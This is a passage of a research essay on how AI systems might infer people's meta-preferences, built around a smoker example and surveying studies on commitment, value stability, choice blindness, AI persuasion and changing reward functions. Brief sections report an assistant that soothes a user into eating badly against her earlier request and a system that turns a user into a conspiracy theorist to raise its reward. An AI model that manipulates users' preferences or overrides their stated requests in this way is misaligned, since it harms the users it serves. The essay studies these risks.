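Simplicity doesn't help here either. A table with 1 in every cell, meaning that she endorses everything she wants, has a very short description, as does a table with −1 in every cell. A realistic table would be longer, because she might disown the craving for the sake of her lungs, be fond of the cigarette after dinner, and not mind a harmless substitute. Under Armstrong's early rule, a system that combined "she endorses everything" with the fully rational reading would buy her cigarettes indefinitely.

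One objection is that a planner that ignores *M* gives no reason to include *M*. A modeller could respond by requiring meta-preferences to affect what the smoker says, but the absurd readings would return in a new form. She might be perfectly sincere and endorse whatever her latest remark approves of, including her joke at a party that she'll give up cigarettes when she's dead. She might also be perfectly insincere, so that every remark means its opposite. Both accounts produce the same words, and both are shorter to describe than the plausible account, in which she means what she says on Sunday, exaggerates to her doctor and jokes with her friends.

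A system needs some normative assumptions to find meta-preferences, so meta-preferences can't replace those assumptions. Armstrong's proposal may still reduce the number a designer has to make. She would otherwise have to decide separately whether addiction, procrastination and prejudice are biases. Under the proposal, she might handle many such cases by assuming that people are roughly sincere when they talk calmly about their own desires. Most smokers would probably accept that assumption about themselves, but they might well reject a programmer's theory of addiction.

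### Borrowing people's judgement of each other

People manage to infer each other's preferences despite the theorem. Most observers would say that the smoker likes cigarettes, cares about her lungs and has trouble with temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation alone.

One way to get those assumptions is from a language model, which has been trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what their friends, enemies and fictional characters really want. Given the smoker's diary and receipts, it would probably give the interpretation that most of those writers would give. It doesn't search for the shortest program, so it wouldn't choose the interpretation in which the smoker is anti-rational.

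This seems a good answer to the practical fear that a system will settle on an absurd reading. The theorem still applies, because the model's training supplies the normative assumption. The designer must also decide whose judgement to borrow, and people's judgements of rationality vary more than the easy cases suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Within one culture, people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. The order of questions can also alter how people assess their own values.

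An account of someone's biases also reflects whoever produced it. The wording of a prompt could affect a language model's account, much as question order affects people's answers. The same model might treat a smoker's craving as a symptom if the prompt presents her diary as a medical history, but as one of her pleasures if the prompt presents it as a memoir. Asking the smoker to judge her own rationality doesn't avoid the problem, since her answer also depends on her history and the wording of the question.

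Researchers have also used human judgement as the standard for testing preference learners. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the three episodes given to their learner and asked which place the diner preferred. The cafe, which the diner had chosen only once, got 54% of the answers, close to the learner's 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so an even split is within the range. The answers count against the idea that people assume someone prefers whatever she chooses most often, but only weakly support the claim that people infer a preference for the cafe even though she chose donuts more often. Evans and colleagues said that finding an alternative to human inferences as a standard for judging algorithms was a priority for later work.

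### Detours and commitments

Some behaviour seems to express a second-order volition directly. For example, a smoker who walks an extra half-mile to avoid the tobacconist seems to want not to act on her craving.

Evans and colleagues' model can represent this. Their naive agent discounts the future hyperbolically but expects her later self to value things as she does now. She takes the short route past the donut store, confident that she'll reach the cafe, but goes in for a donut. Their sophisticated agent discounts in the same way but predicts her later choices correctly, so she foresees giving in and takes a longer route to the cafe.

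For the smoker with hyperbolic discounting, buying a cigarette was worth +1 at the counter but about −0.19 from ten steps away. A naive smoker takes the route past the shop because she expects to resist, and then buys. A sophisticated one will accept a detour that lowers her utility by up to 0.19, as judged from there. Her detour, unlike her purchases, distinguishes her from someone who simply loves smoking, who would have no reason to take it.

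However, a detour often has more than one explanation. In a second experiment, Evans and colleagues told people nothing about the agent's tastes and asked them to explain her route in their own words. Thirty-one people saw her give in, and 40 saw her take the long way round. For those 40, the longer route passed a noodle shop that had closed, which the agent might not have known. Some participants inferred that she had wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. Explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences did better than those based on temptation. Temptation had done best in the experiment that showed people the agent's earlier visits to the cafe, so the detour is good evidence only when the observer already knows something about what she likes.

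Even when a dieter clearly takes a detour to avoid temptation, the detour doesn't show that she wishes she didn't have the craving. Evans and colleagues' model doesn't represent what the agent thinks of her own desires. The agent wants one outcome, predicts that she will choose another, and plans around that prediction. A dieter who would be sorry to lose her appetite would take the same detour around the bakery as one who hated being hungry.

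Commitment contracts should give cleaner evidence. A person who signs one accepts a penalty for failing to do something, or a restriction on her own choices, for no financial benefit. She can only lose by signing unless she expects to need the pressure, so economists often treat demand for these contracts as a sign that people know they have self-control problems.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested that inference in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. They offered contracts for going to the gym more and, unusually, contracts for going less. Many people took the contracts to go more, which did increase attendance, but about half of these people also took a contract to go less.

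Excessive exercise can't explain why so many of the same people would want contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less, though a contract might help some people who do exercise too much. Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to noise in how people valued the contracts. People may also think an offer to commit sounds worthwhile in itself, or find it awkward to refuse. Take-up had little connection with separate measures of people's inconsistency over time or their beliefs about it. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for contracts fell. We would expect demand to rise if people were signing because they understood their own weakness.

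A smoker's acceptance of a contract to quit is therefore much weaker evidence of what she thinks of her craving than it appears. Suppose that 40 out of 100 smokers want to be held to quitting, and that 30 of the others would agree to almost any contract. If all 70 sign a contract to quit, only 57% of the signatures come from smokers who want to be held to it. Offering the opposite contract, to smoke at least ten cigarettes a day, would help to separate the groups, since the 30 would sign that too. Few designers would want to make that offer about cigarettes, but they could offer opposite contracts about something harmless to find out how readily a user agrees to things.

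The result is probably weaker evidence against commitments that people think up themselves. Nobody suggests that the smoker throw out her ashtrays or walk home by the canal, so politeness can't explain why she does it. An assistant that asks "Would you like me to block this for you?" is offering a commitment, as Carrera and colleagues did in their experiment.

### What "I wish I didn't want this" reports

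Speech is the most convenient source of evidence because people can state a second-order desire, but the same sentence can express different states of mind. A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want to smoke" may want her craving to go away. She may believe that smoking is bad for people and be expressing that belief in personal terms. Or she may want to be, and be seen as, the sort of person who feels that way.

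The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "belief in belief" for the conviction that it is good to believe something, which a person can have without believing the thing itself. For example, someone may describe herself as a religious believer because she thinks faith is a fine thing. This confusion is harder to detect with second-order desires, because they are themselves about what it would be good to want. The same person could say "I would prefer not to want cigarettes" or "it is good to think of smoking as something one shouldn't want" in the same tone. Only the first expresses a preference about her craving, and she may not know which she means.

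For smoking, one can get round the difficulty fairly well by asking whether it is bad for her and whether people who disown the craving tend to do better than people who don't. This works because lung cancer is bad by almost anyone's values. But "bad" and "better" depend on values, and the system was asking about her attitudes to find out what her values were. A system can't check whether the man who is ashamed of wanting to read novels on Sundays has good reason for his shame without first deciding how much leisure matters in his life.

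A smoker's remark that she wishes she didn't smoke can be better evidence that she disowns her craving when she has something to lose by saying it. Suppose that half of all smokers disown their craving, and that at the doctor's 95% of them say they wish they didn't smoke, as do 80% of the rest. Hearing the remark there raises the probability that a smoker disowns her craving from 50% to only 54%. Among friends who smoke and would tease her for it, perhaps 30% of those who disown their craving would say it and 3% of the rest, so hearing it there would raise the probability to 91%.

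These percentages are invented, and a designer would struggle to measure the real ones. To find out how often smokers who don't disown their craving say that they do, a researcher would first have to know which smokers don't disown it. Researchers can measure how much people's answers change with the audience, but they need a further assumption to decide which audience hears the truth, because a smoker might exaggerate her regret to her doctor or hide it from her friends.

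Sincere people can also overstate their meta-preferences, because they state them generally and haven't thought about the exceptions. Armstrong's early post *Learning (meta-)preferences* retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would say they never want to choose like that, since a third option shouldn't reverse their ranking of the first two. Yet at a dinner party many of them would take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, and which slice that is depends on the other slices. Armstrong thinks a person could reasonably endorse the exception when she meets it.

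The smoker's "I never want to smoke again" could have similar exceptions, such as a cigar with her father on his eightieth birthday. A system that applied the statement literally would enforce a rule she never quite adopted. It could ask about particular cases instead, but then Armstrong's worry about the choice of questions applies. She would make exceptions if the questions described affectionate occasions for smoking, but none if they described hospital scenes.

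### Observers and the true self

If people can't reliably report which preferences they endorse, developers might ask annotators to read a user's messages and label the preferences she would stand by, then train a model to do the same. Research on the "true self" suggests how those labels could be wrong.

In Newman, Bloom and Knobe's (2014) first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed for the better, such as a neglectful father becoming a devoted one, for the worse, or in neutral ways, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. For each change, participants chose whether the cause was the person's true self (the deepest part of his being), his surface self (what he had learned from society or other people), or neither. They chose the true self more often when the change was morally good.

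The second study, with 201 participants, tested whether this depends on the observer's own values. Some of the people described had changed in a direction the researchers classed as conservative, such as from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy. Others had changed in a liberal direction, such as from sexism to treating men and women as equals. Participants were more inclined to see a true self emerging when the change fitted their own politics. In a third study, the general pattern did not depend on whether a belief or a feeling seemed to cause the behaviour.

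Lee and Feldman's *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* reports a preregistered replication of the first two studies with 803 Americans. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1 and indicates how much of the variation in people's answers is associated with the factor under study, once other factors are set aside.

| What the researchers compared | Newman and colleagues | Lee and Feldman |
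|---|---|---|
| Good, bad and neutral changes, choosing between selves | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good, bad and neutral changes, on a rating scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Whether the change fits the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Lee and Feldman expected the effects in the first study to shrink because the original sample was small. The effects did shrink, but they remained large. The political effect went from barely detectable to the largest of the three. Lee and Feldman had let participants call themselves independent instead of making everyone choose between liberal and conservative, which may have left people with clearer views in the two main groups. The original estimate was also very imprecise, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.11. Some examples are also odd. Moving from greed to generosity counts as a liberal change, though most conservatives would presumably approve of it.

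These studies were about the true self and didn't mention second-order desires, so they don't directly show that observers misjudge what people endorse. But the two questions are close, as Knobe's heroin example suggested. An annotator who disapproves of cigarettes could easily read a smoker's passing complaint as a deep rejection of her craving. If a religious man is attracted to other men and believes that he shouldn't be, a liberal annotator might label the belief as imposed by his upbringing, and a conservative one might say the same of the attraction. Both would believe they were reporting what the man endorses.

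Rewording the question may not remove the influence of annotators' moral views. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) cites earlier research which found that observers' moral views also affect their beliefs about what a person values and whether she has shown weakness of will. If a designer preferred Watson's theory to Frankfurt's and asked annotators what the smoker values, instead of which desires are truly hers, their moral opinions would influence those answers too.

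High agreement among annotators would not show that their labels are correct. If all of them disapprove of smoking, they may agree that the willing addict wishes he could stop, and a model trained on their labels would learn to repeat the mistake confidently. The system would then use this supposed second-order desire to justify overriding his preference to smoke. Although built to correct people's preferences by their own standards, it would be applying the annotators' standards, and its accuracy scores would not reveal this.

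Designers could look for the bias with matched cases. For example, they could take a message in which a woman says that she smokes every day, feels restless when she can't and sometimes wishes she could give it up, and change only "smokes" to "runs". If annotators or a model label the smoker as disowning her habit but not the runner, the difference didn't come from anything either of them said about it. Part of the difference might still be legitimate, since more smokers than runners may want to stop. But researchers would have to establish that from other evidence, and it still wouldn't show what this particular smoker thinks.

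## Whether meta-preferences are more stable than first-order preferences

A system that infers what the smoker thinks of her craving will keep acting on that inference, so it matters how long her view lasts. One reason to defer to her wish to quit is the idea that the wish lasts while cravings come and go. If that were true, the system could learn the wish once and rely on it.

Stability could mean four things. The smoker might give the same answer when someone asks again next year, or when someone words the question differently. She might также keep her view after hearing a good argument against it, or after quitting and living for a year without cigarettes. Stability in one of these senses doesn't guarantee stability in the others. For example, she may hold an opinion for forty years without anyone challenging it, then give it up the first time someone does.

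Researchers have mostly run these tests on things that only resemble second-order desires, such as broad personal values, principles people want their choices to follow, and goals for changing one's personality. The closer the resemblance, the more the results apply to the smoker's wish.

### Retesting values, patience and appetite for risk

Psychologists have often retested people's values, and many have used Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, benevolence, hedonism and power. Researchers may ask people how important social order is to them, or how much they resemble a fictional person who wants to be very successful. The answers are fairly close to what Watson called a person's values, since they concern what she thinks is worth pursuing. They are further from second-order desires, because the researchers don't ask whether she wishes she wanted something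 less. A smoker could rate security highly all her life and still change her mind twice about whether she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020 and tested whether their rankings by how much they cared about each value stayed the same. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place, and 0 that the old ranking didn't help predict the new one. The average correlation was about 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart and 0.44 over the whole 12 years. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for a value in 2008 had about a 65% chance of being in the top half in 2020, compared with 50% by chance alone.

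Some of this instability is probably measurement noise. Rankings from surveys three years apart correlated almost as strongly as rankings from surveys one year apart (0.525 against 0.54), which is hard to explain if people's values were steadily drifting. If nobody's values change within a year, noise alone keeps the one-year correlation below 1. Dividing the 2008–2020 correlation of 0.44 by 0.54 then suggests that the true rankings in those years correlated at about 0.8.

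That is respectable, but some first-order preferences are about as stable, including how steeply people discount the future. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites earlier work in which Kirby and colleagues retested people's discounting after five weeks and after a year. A review, *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, describes the one-year reliability of discounting for money as comparable to that of personality traits. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* found lower reliability across three sessions.

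| What researchers retested | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic values, Dutch adults | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
| Basic values, Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.44 on average |
| Discounting, Kirby and colleagues | 5 weeks | 0.77 |
| Discounting, Kirby and colleagues | 1 year | 0.71 |
| Discounting, three-session study | between sessions | 0.52 to 0.59 |

Comparing the stability of meta-preferences and first-order preferences can mislead when the two are measured differently, as research on risk shows. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents and separated lasting differences between people from random error. The reliable share was 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks and 0.60 when they reported how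 often they did risky things, but only 0.25 when they chose between options in tasks such as lotteries. Someone who compared survey answers about values with lottery choices would conclude that the higher-level attitude was more stable, but the difference may come from the method, since a similar gap appears between two ways of measuring attitudes to risk.

The most reliable reports of risky behaviour were about smoking, at 0.91. A smoker's habit may therefore be easier to predict than anything she says about her values. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that such reports can reflect addiction and opportunity as well as appetite for risk, so the steadiness of her habit isn't evidence that she endorses it. If an addiction can be steadier than a value, stability can't be what gives a desire its authority, and that includes her wish to quit.

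The evidence for stability is better for the values that people care most about. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that more important values were generally more stable. They did not find this pattern for personality traits. They suggest that acting on a value strengthens it, and that people act more on the values they rank highly. If so, a smoker who has organised much of her life around her health should be less likely to change her mind than one who mentions her health in passing. The people who completed both surveys had an average age of 54. They were older than those who dropped out and put more weight on security and following rules, so their values may have been unusually stable.

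Rankings can also hide changes that everyone shares. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two long German panels, one of highly educated peace activists and one representative of the general population. People's values kept changing until about the age of 40. With age, they cared less about success and power and more about other people and social order. If all smokers came to care less about seeming daring and more about seeing their children grow up, their ranking could stay the same even though they had all changed their view of smoking. The literature behind these findings is also small. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, the first systematic review of longitudinal studies that use Schwartz's values, found 19 publications.

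Goals to change one's own personality are much closer to second-order desires. Someone who wants to become more conscientious wants, among other things, to care more about finishing what she starts. In "Volitional Personality Trait Change" (2015), Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley followed people for 16 weeks and found that those who began with a goal of increasing a trait tended to report increases in it. Such goals can apparently last long enough to have an effect, but the study doesn't show that people keep them longer than their other desires. A goal may also fade because it succeeded, as when a smoker loses her craving and no longer has a reason to wish it away.

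### When a principle and a choice collide

Another way to compare the two levels is to see which one people change when they conflict. In "When Choices Are Mistakes" (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to obey, such as transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. They then had them choose between lotteries. When a person's choices broke a rule she had adopted, they let her revise either the choices or the rule. Many people wanted to follow the standard rules, and many revised their choices to fit them.

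Wanting one's own choices to be transitive is a preference about preferences, and it resembles what Armstrong calls a decision desideratum. Of all the experiments, this one is therefore the closest in form to the question of whether meta-preferences are more stable than first-order ones, and the meta-preferences held up well.

Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball found something similar in "Reconsidering Risk Aversion" (2020). They asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement in hypothetical cases, showed them where their answers conflicted with the axioms of expected utility theory, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised answers fitted the axioms better, except for one axiom connected with regret, which people seem to have had a reason for violating. These students hadn't first said which principles they wanted to follow, so the study is weaker evidence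 about meta-preferences than Nielsen and Rehbeck's.

People in both experiments may have moved towards the rules partly because pointing out an inconsistency hints that it needs fixing. More importantly, hardly anyone is attached to an intransitive choice between lotteries. A participant who sees that she has broken her own rule can fix this by ticking a different box. But the smoker has seen the conflict between her craving and her wish many times, and seeing it again doesn't make the craving go away. If she resolves the conflict after years of this, she might do so by giving up the wish. The experiments support the narrower claim that people who break a principle through a slip or a miscalculation usually side with the principle when they notice.

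### Defending answers one did not give

A group of Swedish experiments casts doubt on how stable people's principles are. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

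In "Lifting the Veil of Morality" (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg moved from taste in faces, a clearly first-order preference, to moral attitudes. They gave 160 people a paper survey on either general moral principles or current controversies, such as the conduct of a war. As people turned the pages, a strip of paper came off the survey, reversing the meaning of two statements they had already rated. When the experimenter asked them to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected.

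A person might judge her own desires by a moral principle, so this comes closer to the smoker's wish than the photographs do. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody asked the participants which of their desires they disowned. The result may mean that people have few settled principles and make them up when asked. A more modest reading is that people trust a form in their own handwriting and argue for whatever it seems to commit them to, in which case they might still hold their original view and return to it the next day.

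Later experiments give some support to each. "False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes" (Strandberg et al., 2018) found that a false record of people's answers could shift their political attitudes, and that the shift was still there a week later. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure with political statements in Argentina and could also reverse people's answers without their noticing. But some of the original attitude evidently survived, because people were less confident about the reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. The Argentine experiment also didn't change how people intended to vote, although an earlier Swedish one had.

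These results matter for any assistant that keeps notes about its user. Suppose it wrongly records that the smoker is at peace with her habit, then reminds her of this a month later and asks why. She may accept the record and give good reasons for it, and the assistant would then have a detailed, sincere endorsement that its own error had produced. Asking for her reasons is a poor way to check the record because it helps the false answer persist.

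### How two descriptions can create opposite values

In choice blindness, people start with a view and lose track of it, but the smoker will often have no view at first. The first description she encounters can then determine her view, as in Armstrong's liposuction example. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a person likes bacon and wants to stay slim, and liposuction, which Armstrong assumes costs nothing, would allow both. The objection to the operation starts with a weight of zero and gains weight only if the operation is first described as cheating rather than optimising.

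The attitudes above could develop in the same way. Someone who first hears liposuction described as cheating may come to disapprove of her own wish for easy results. Someone who first hears it described as optimising may come to accept that all human enhancements are fine, which Armstrong counts as a meta-value because holding it means disowning the objection to liposuction. Either way, her higher-order attitude would protect the view she happened to acquire first. A smoker may first hear nicotine gum called a crutch or a medicine, which could determine whether she is ashamed of wanting it.

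Armstrong's procedure averages over possible futures, which hides this split. If she hears the unfriendly description in half of the futures and gives her objection a weight of 0.6 in those and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.3, a mild objection that she would hold in none of them. If the designer included more futures with the friendly description, so that she heard the unfriendly one in only a fifth of them, the average would fall to 0.12. Armstrong rules out undue influence by the AI, but that doesn't settle which mix of futures is right, because friends, doctors and advertisers also choose their words.

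Argument can likewise lead to several different outcomes. Armstrong imagines a person who holds that humans have souls and pigs don't, so people may eat pigs but must not defile the human body with liposuction. If this person stops believing in souls, they may decide that a capacity for complex thought and suffering is what matters, and give up pork. They may conclude that talk of defilement makes no sense and accept every enhancement. Or they may keep both of their old views and say that eating pigs and avoiding liposuction are natural and traditional. A researcher who retested only the conclusions would judge the person's views stable in the third case, although the reasons behind them had been replaced.

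The form of a question affects how stable the answers look. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* tested this with people's life values. Real changes in those values should take years, so differences that appear within minutes must come mostly from the method of asking. The paper found that people answer more consistently when they pick the best and worst items from a set than when they rank items. If a designer finds that users' meta-preferences are stable, that may be partly because the questionnaire used a reliable method.

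### How far AI persuasion reaches

Besides choosing a description, an AI system can answer each of a person's replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

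The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters they had coached. Whether the claims were true made little difference to how well they persuaded. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

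The effect also extended to behaviour. In another study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

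None of these outcomes is a preference about a preference. The experiments measured opinions about policy and small gifts of money, and no one asked whether people wished they cared more about children abroad. The closest measure was a questionnaire about how the donors' conversation partners had tried to persuade them. It covered seven techniques, including two that appeal to how people see themselves, identity labelling (encouraging people to think of themselves as the kind of person who gives) and anticipated regret. People rated the AI system higher than the canvassers on all seven. But Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the system to use a different technique, giving facts about what a donation achieves, and they warn that high ratings on every technique may just reflect a sense of having been convinced.

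There is still reason to think a meta-preference would move. The smoker's wish depends on what she believes cigarettes do to her lungs, so three dozen claims that a few cigarettes do little harm could weaken it without mentioning it, even if the claims were false. Her wish might be more stable than an opinion about a policy she had barely considered, since it matters more to her and she has held it for years. An experimenter could test this by asking people, before and after such a conversation and again some months later, which of their habits they disown.

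Because the effect decays, a system that asked the smoker for her view at the end of a long talk would catch the effect near its peak, and might store as her settled preference a change that would mostly fade by next year. But the people in these experiments had at most a few such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, and someone with an assistant on her phone might do so every day.

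### When the earlier and the later self disagree

Suppose the smoker disowns her craving in January, but by December she is content to smoke and thinks her old wish was self-righteous. She now sees the change as growing up, though in January she would have called it a relapse. She can say clearly on either date which preferences she endorses, but asking her doesn't settle which date's answer to use.

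*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which an assistant causes the change. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant learned during training that soothing her worries leads to more satisfaction than encouraging good habits, so it soothes them. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

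Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by extending the standard model of an agent making decisions over time, in which one fixed reward function scores everything that happens. They add a cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, and give each θ its own reward function. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. They call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

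In their simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, he rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next one at +100. A system that adds up his reactions reaches a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so it converts him. A system that relies on his initial reward function leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and converts him back whenever he recovers.

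They compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | hers at each moment | rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | hers at the end | rewards any change she ends up approving |
| Initial | hers at the start | can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts | what hers would have been without the AI | gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
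| Constrained real-time | hers at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | hers now, looking one step ahead | some influence pays off in a single step |
| Privileged | whichever state the designer considers correct | the designer has to know which it is |
| Unanimous | that of every self she could become | often allows only inaction |

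Coaxing could satisfy the final rule, just as it could satisfy Kanwal and Tran's limit on dissatisfaction at the end of a period. Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and Evans and colleagues' correction of cognitive biases under the privileged rule. A proposal that always follows the smoker's second-order desires belongs there too, but it must specify the date of the desires it follows as well as their level, because her January wish and her December wish are both second-order.

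Picking the right self may not be enough. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of becoming a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he does, he hates it, and scores each further step at −10. An assistant that followed his original ambition would keep him writing for the rest of his life. That ambition could have stayed the same through years of retests, rewordings and arguments and still failed the last of the four tests, which is living with the result.

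The mathematics also doesn't show which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the numbers stay the same but the story changes. The −100 could represent a smoker's dislike of being nagged about her habit, and the +100 her gratitude for the reminders once she has quit. They also concede that their model can't represent a meta-preference directly, because its reward functions score states and actions but not the change from one reward function to another. They suggest that adding such scores might help capture when influence is legitimate.

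Those scores would represent what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences, which concern how a person's preferences form, whatever they turn out to be. The smoker might accept becoming a contented smoker if she got there by thinking it over, but not if an assistant had steered her there. Her January and December selves could agree on that even though they disagree about cigarettes. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. This suggests telling the December smoker exactly what the assistant did and seeing whether she still approves. If she objects, her earlier approval depended on not knowing. If she still approves, the test is less informative, because the assistant may also have changed her standards for influence.

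Disclosing how a new attitude arose doesn't help when the attitude is an attachment. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She currently much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love that child and prefer having had them to having had any other. She would hold this preference even knowing exactly how it came about, yet her future gladness seems a poor reason not to wait. Deborah would probably endorse either choice afterwards, but another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, would regret either. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards until she wished she hadn't bothered, and if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

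Pettigrew proposes that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average, so she has to decide how much weight to give each self. In his example, the weights can determine which job Aneri should choose. Her options are a job in conservation, which suits her present values, and one in the police, which would frustrate them. Police work would probably teach her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

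Suppose, with invented numbers, that conservation is worth 6 to Aneri both now and later, since her values would stay the same if she chose it. Joining the police is worth 3 by her present values and 6.5 by the values she would acquire. If her future self has a weight of *w* and her present self has 1 − *w*, joining the police scores 3 + 3.5*w*. That exceeds 6 only if *w* is above about 0.86, so she should join the police only if her present self has a weight below about 0.14. The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to both selves, a serious assumption to which Pettigrew devotes a chapter.

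Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, wants his values to change, whereas Aneri only expects hers to. He values seriousness even when he is with friends, but would like to care a little less about it and a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does. He is sure that spending more time with her would have that effect. Averaging how his present and future selves value serious and frivolous evenings would ignore this wish, and so treat him exactly like a man who expected Gail to change him and dreaded it. To distinguish Giang from that man, his present self must assign a value to the change in his values as well as to the evenings, much as Jeffrey's smoker put a value on which preference she had. Even then, how much the wish counts depends on the weight given to the self who has it, and Giang may no longer have it once he resembles Gail.

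## Tests and rules in recommender systems and AI assistants

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or articles a person sees next, and most of them learn from what people do. This makes them one of the few places where researchers have compared giving people what they choose with giving them what they wish they chose. Someone may scroll until one in the morning and wish she didn't want to, much as a smoker may wish she didn't want to smoke. A single article matters much less than a cigarette, but the conflict is similar.

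### What a feed learns from twelve seconds

A social media feed scores each post largely by predicting how the user will react to it. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted share ten times as much. The formula also deducts points for clickbait and fake accounts.

Brown uses Frankfurt's theory to criticise this. He holds that authenticity depends partly on acting from desires that one reflectively endorses. Suppose a user spends twelve seconds on a video. The user may have enjoyed it, hated it, or been distracted by a spouse, or it may have caught his eye although he thinks such videos are a waste of time. A system that records only the twelve seconds will show him more such videos in every case. Brown concludes that feeds built on behavioural signals frustrate second-order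 desires by design.

The example shows that the feed has no information about what the user endorses, but if people mostly approve of what they watch, it will still give them what they endorse most of the time. Brown's best evidence that people often don't approve is an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their own phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks of the study, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. The gym experiment showed that people accept commitments for many reasons, but politeness is unlikely to explain why they would keep one for weeks. The limits still don't show which posts these people wish they hadn't wanted.

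### Two selves and one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a platform could make its users worse off even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest who emptied it hopes someone will take the bowl away.

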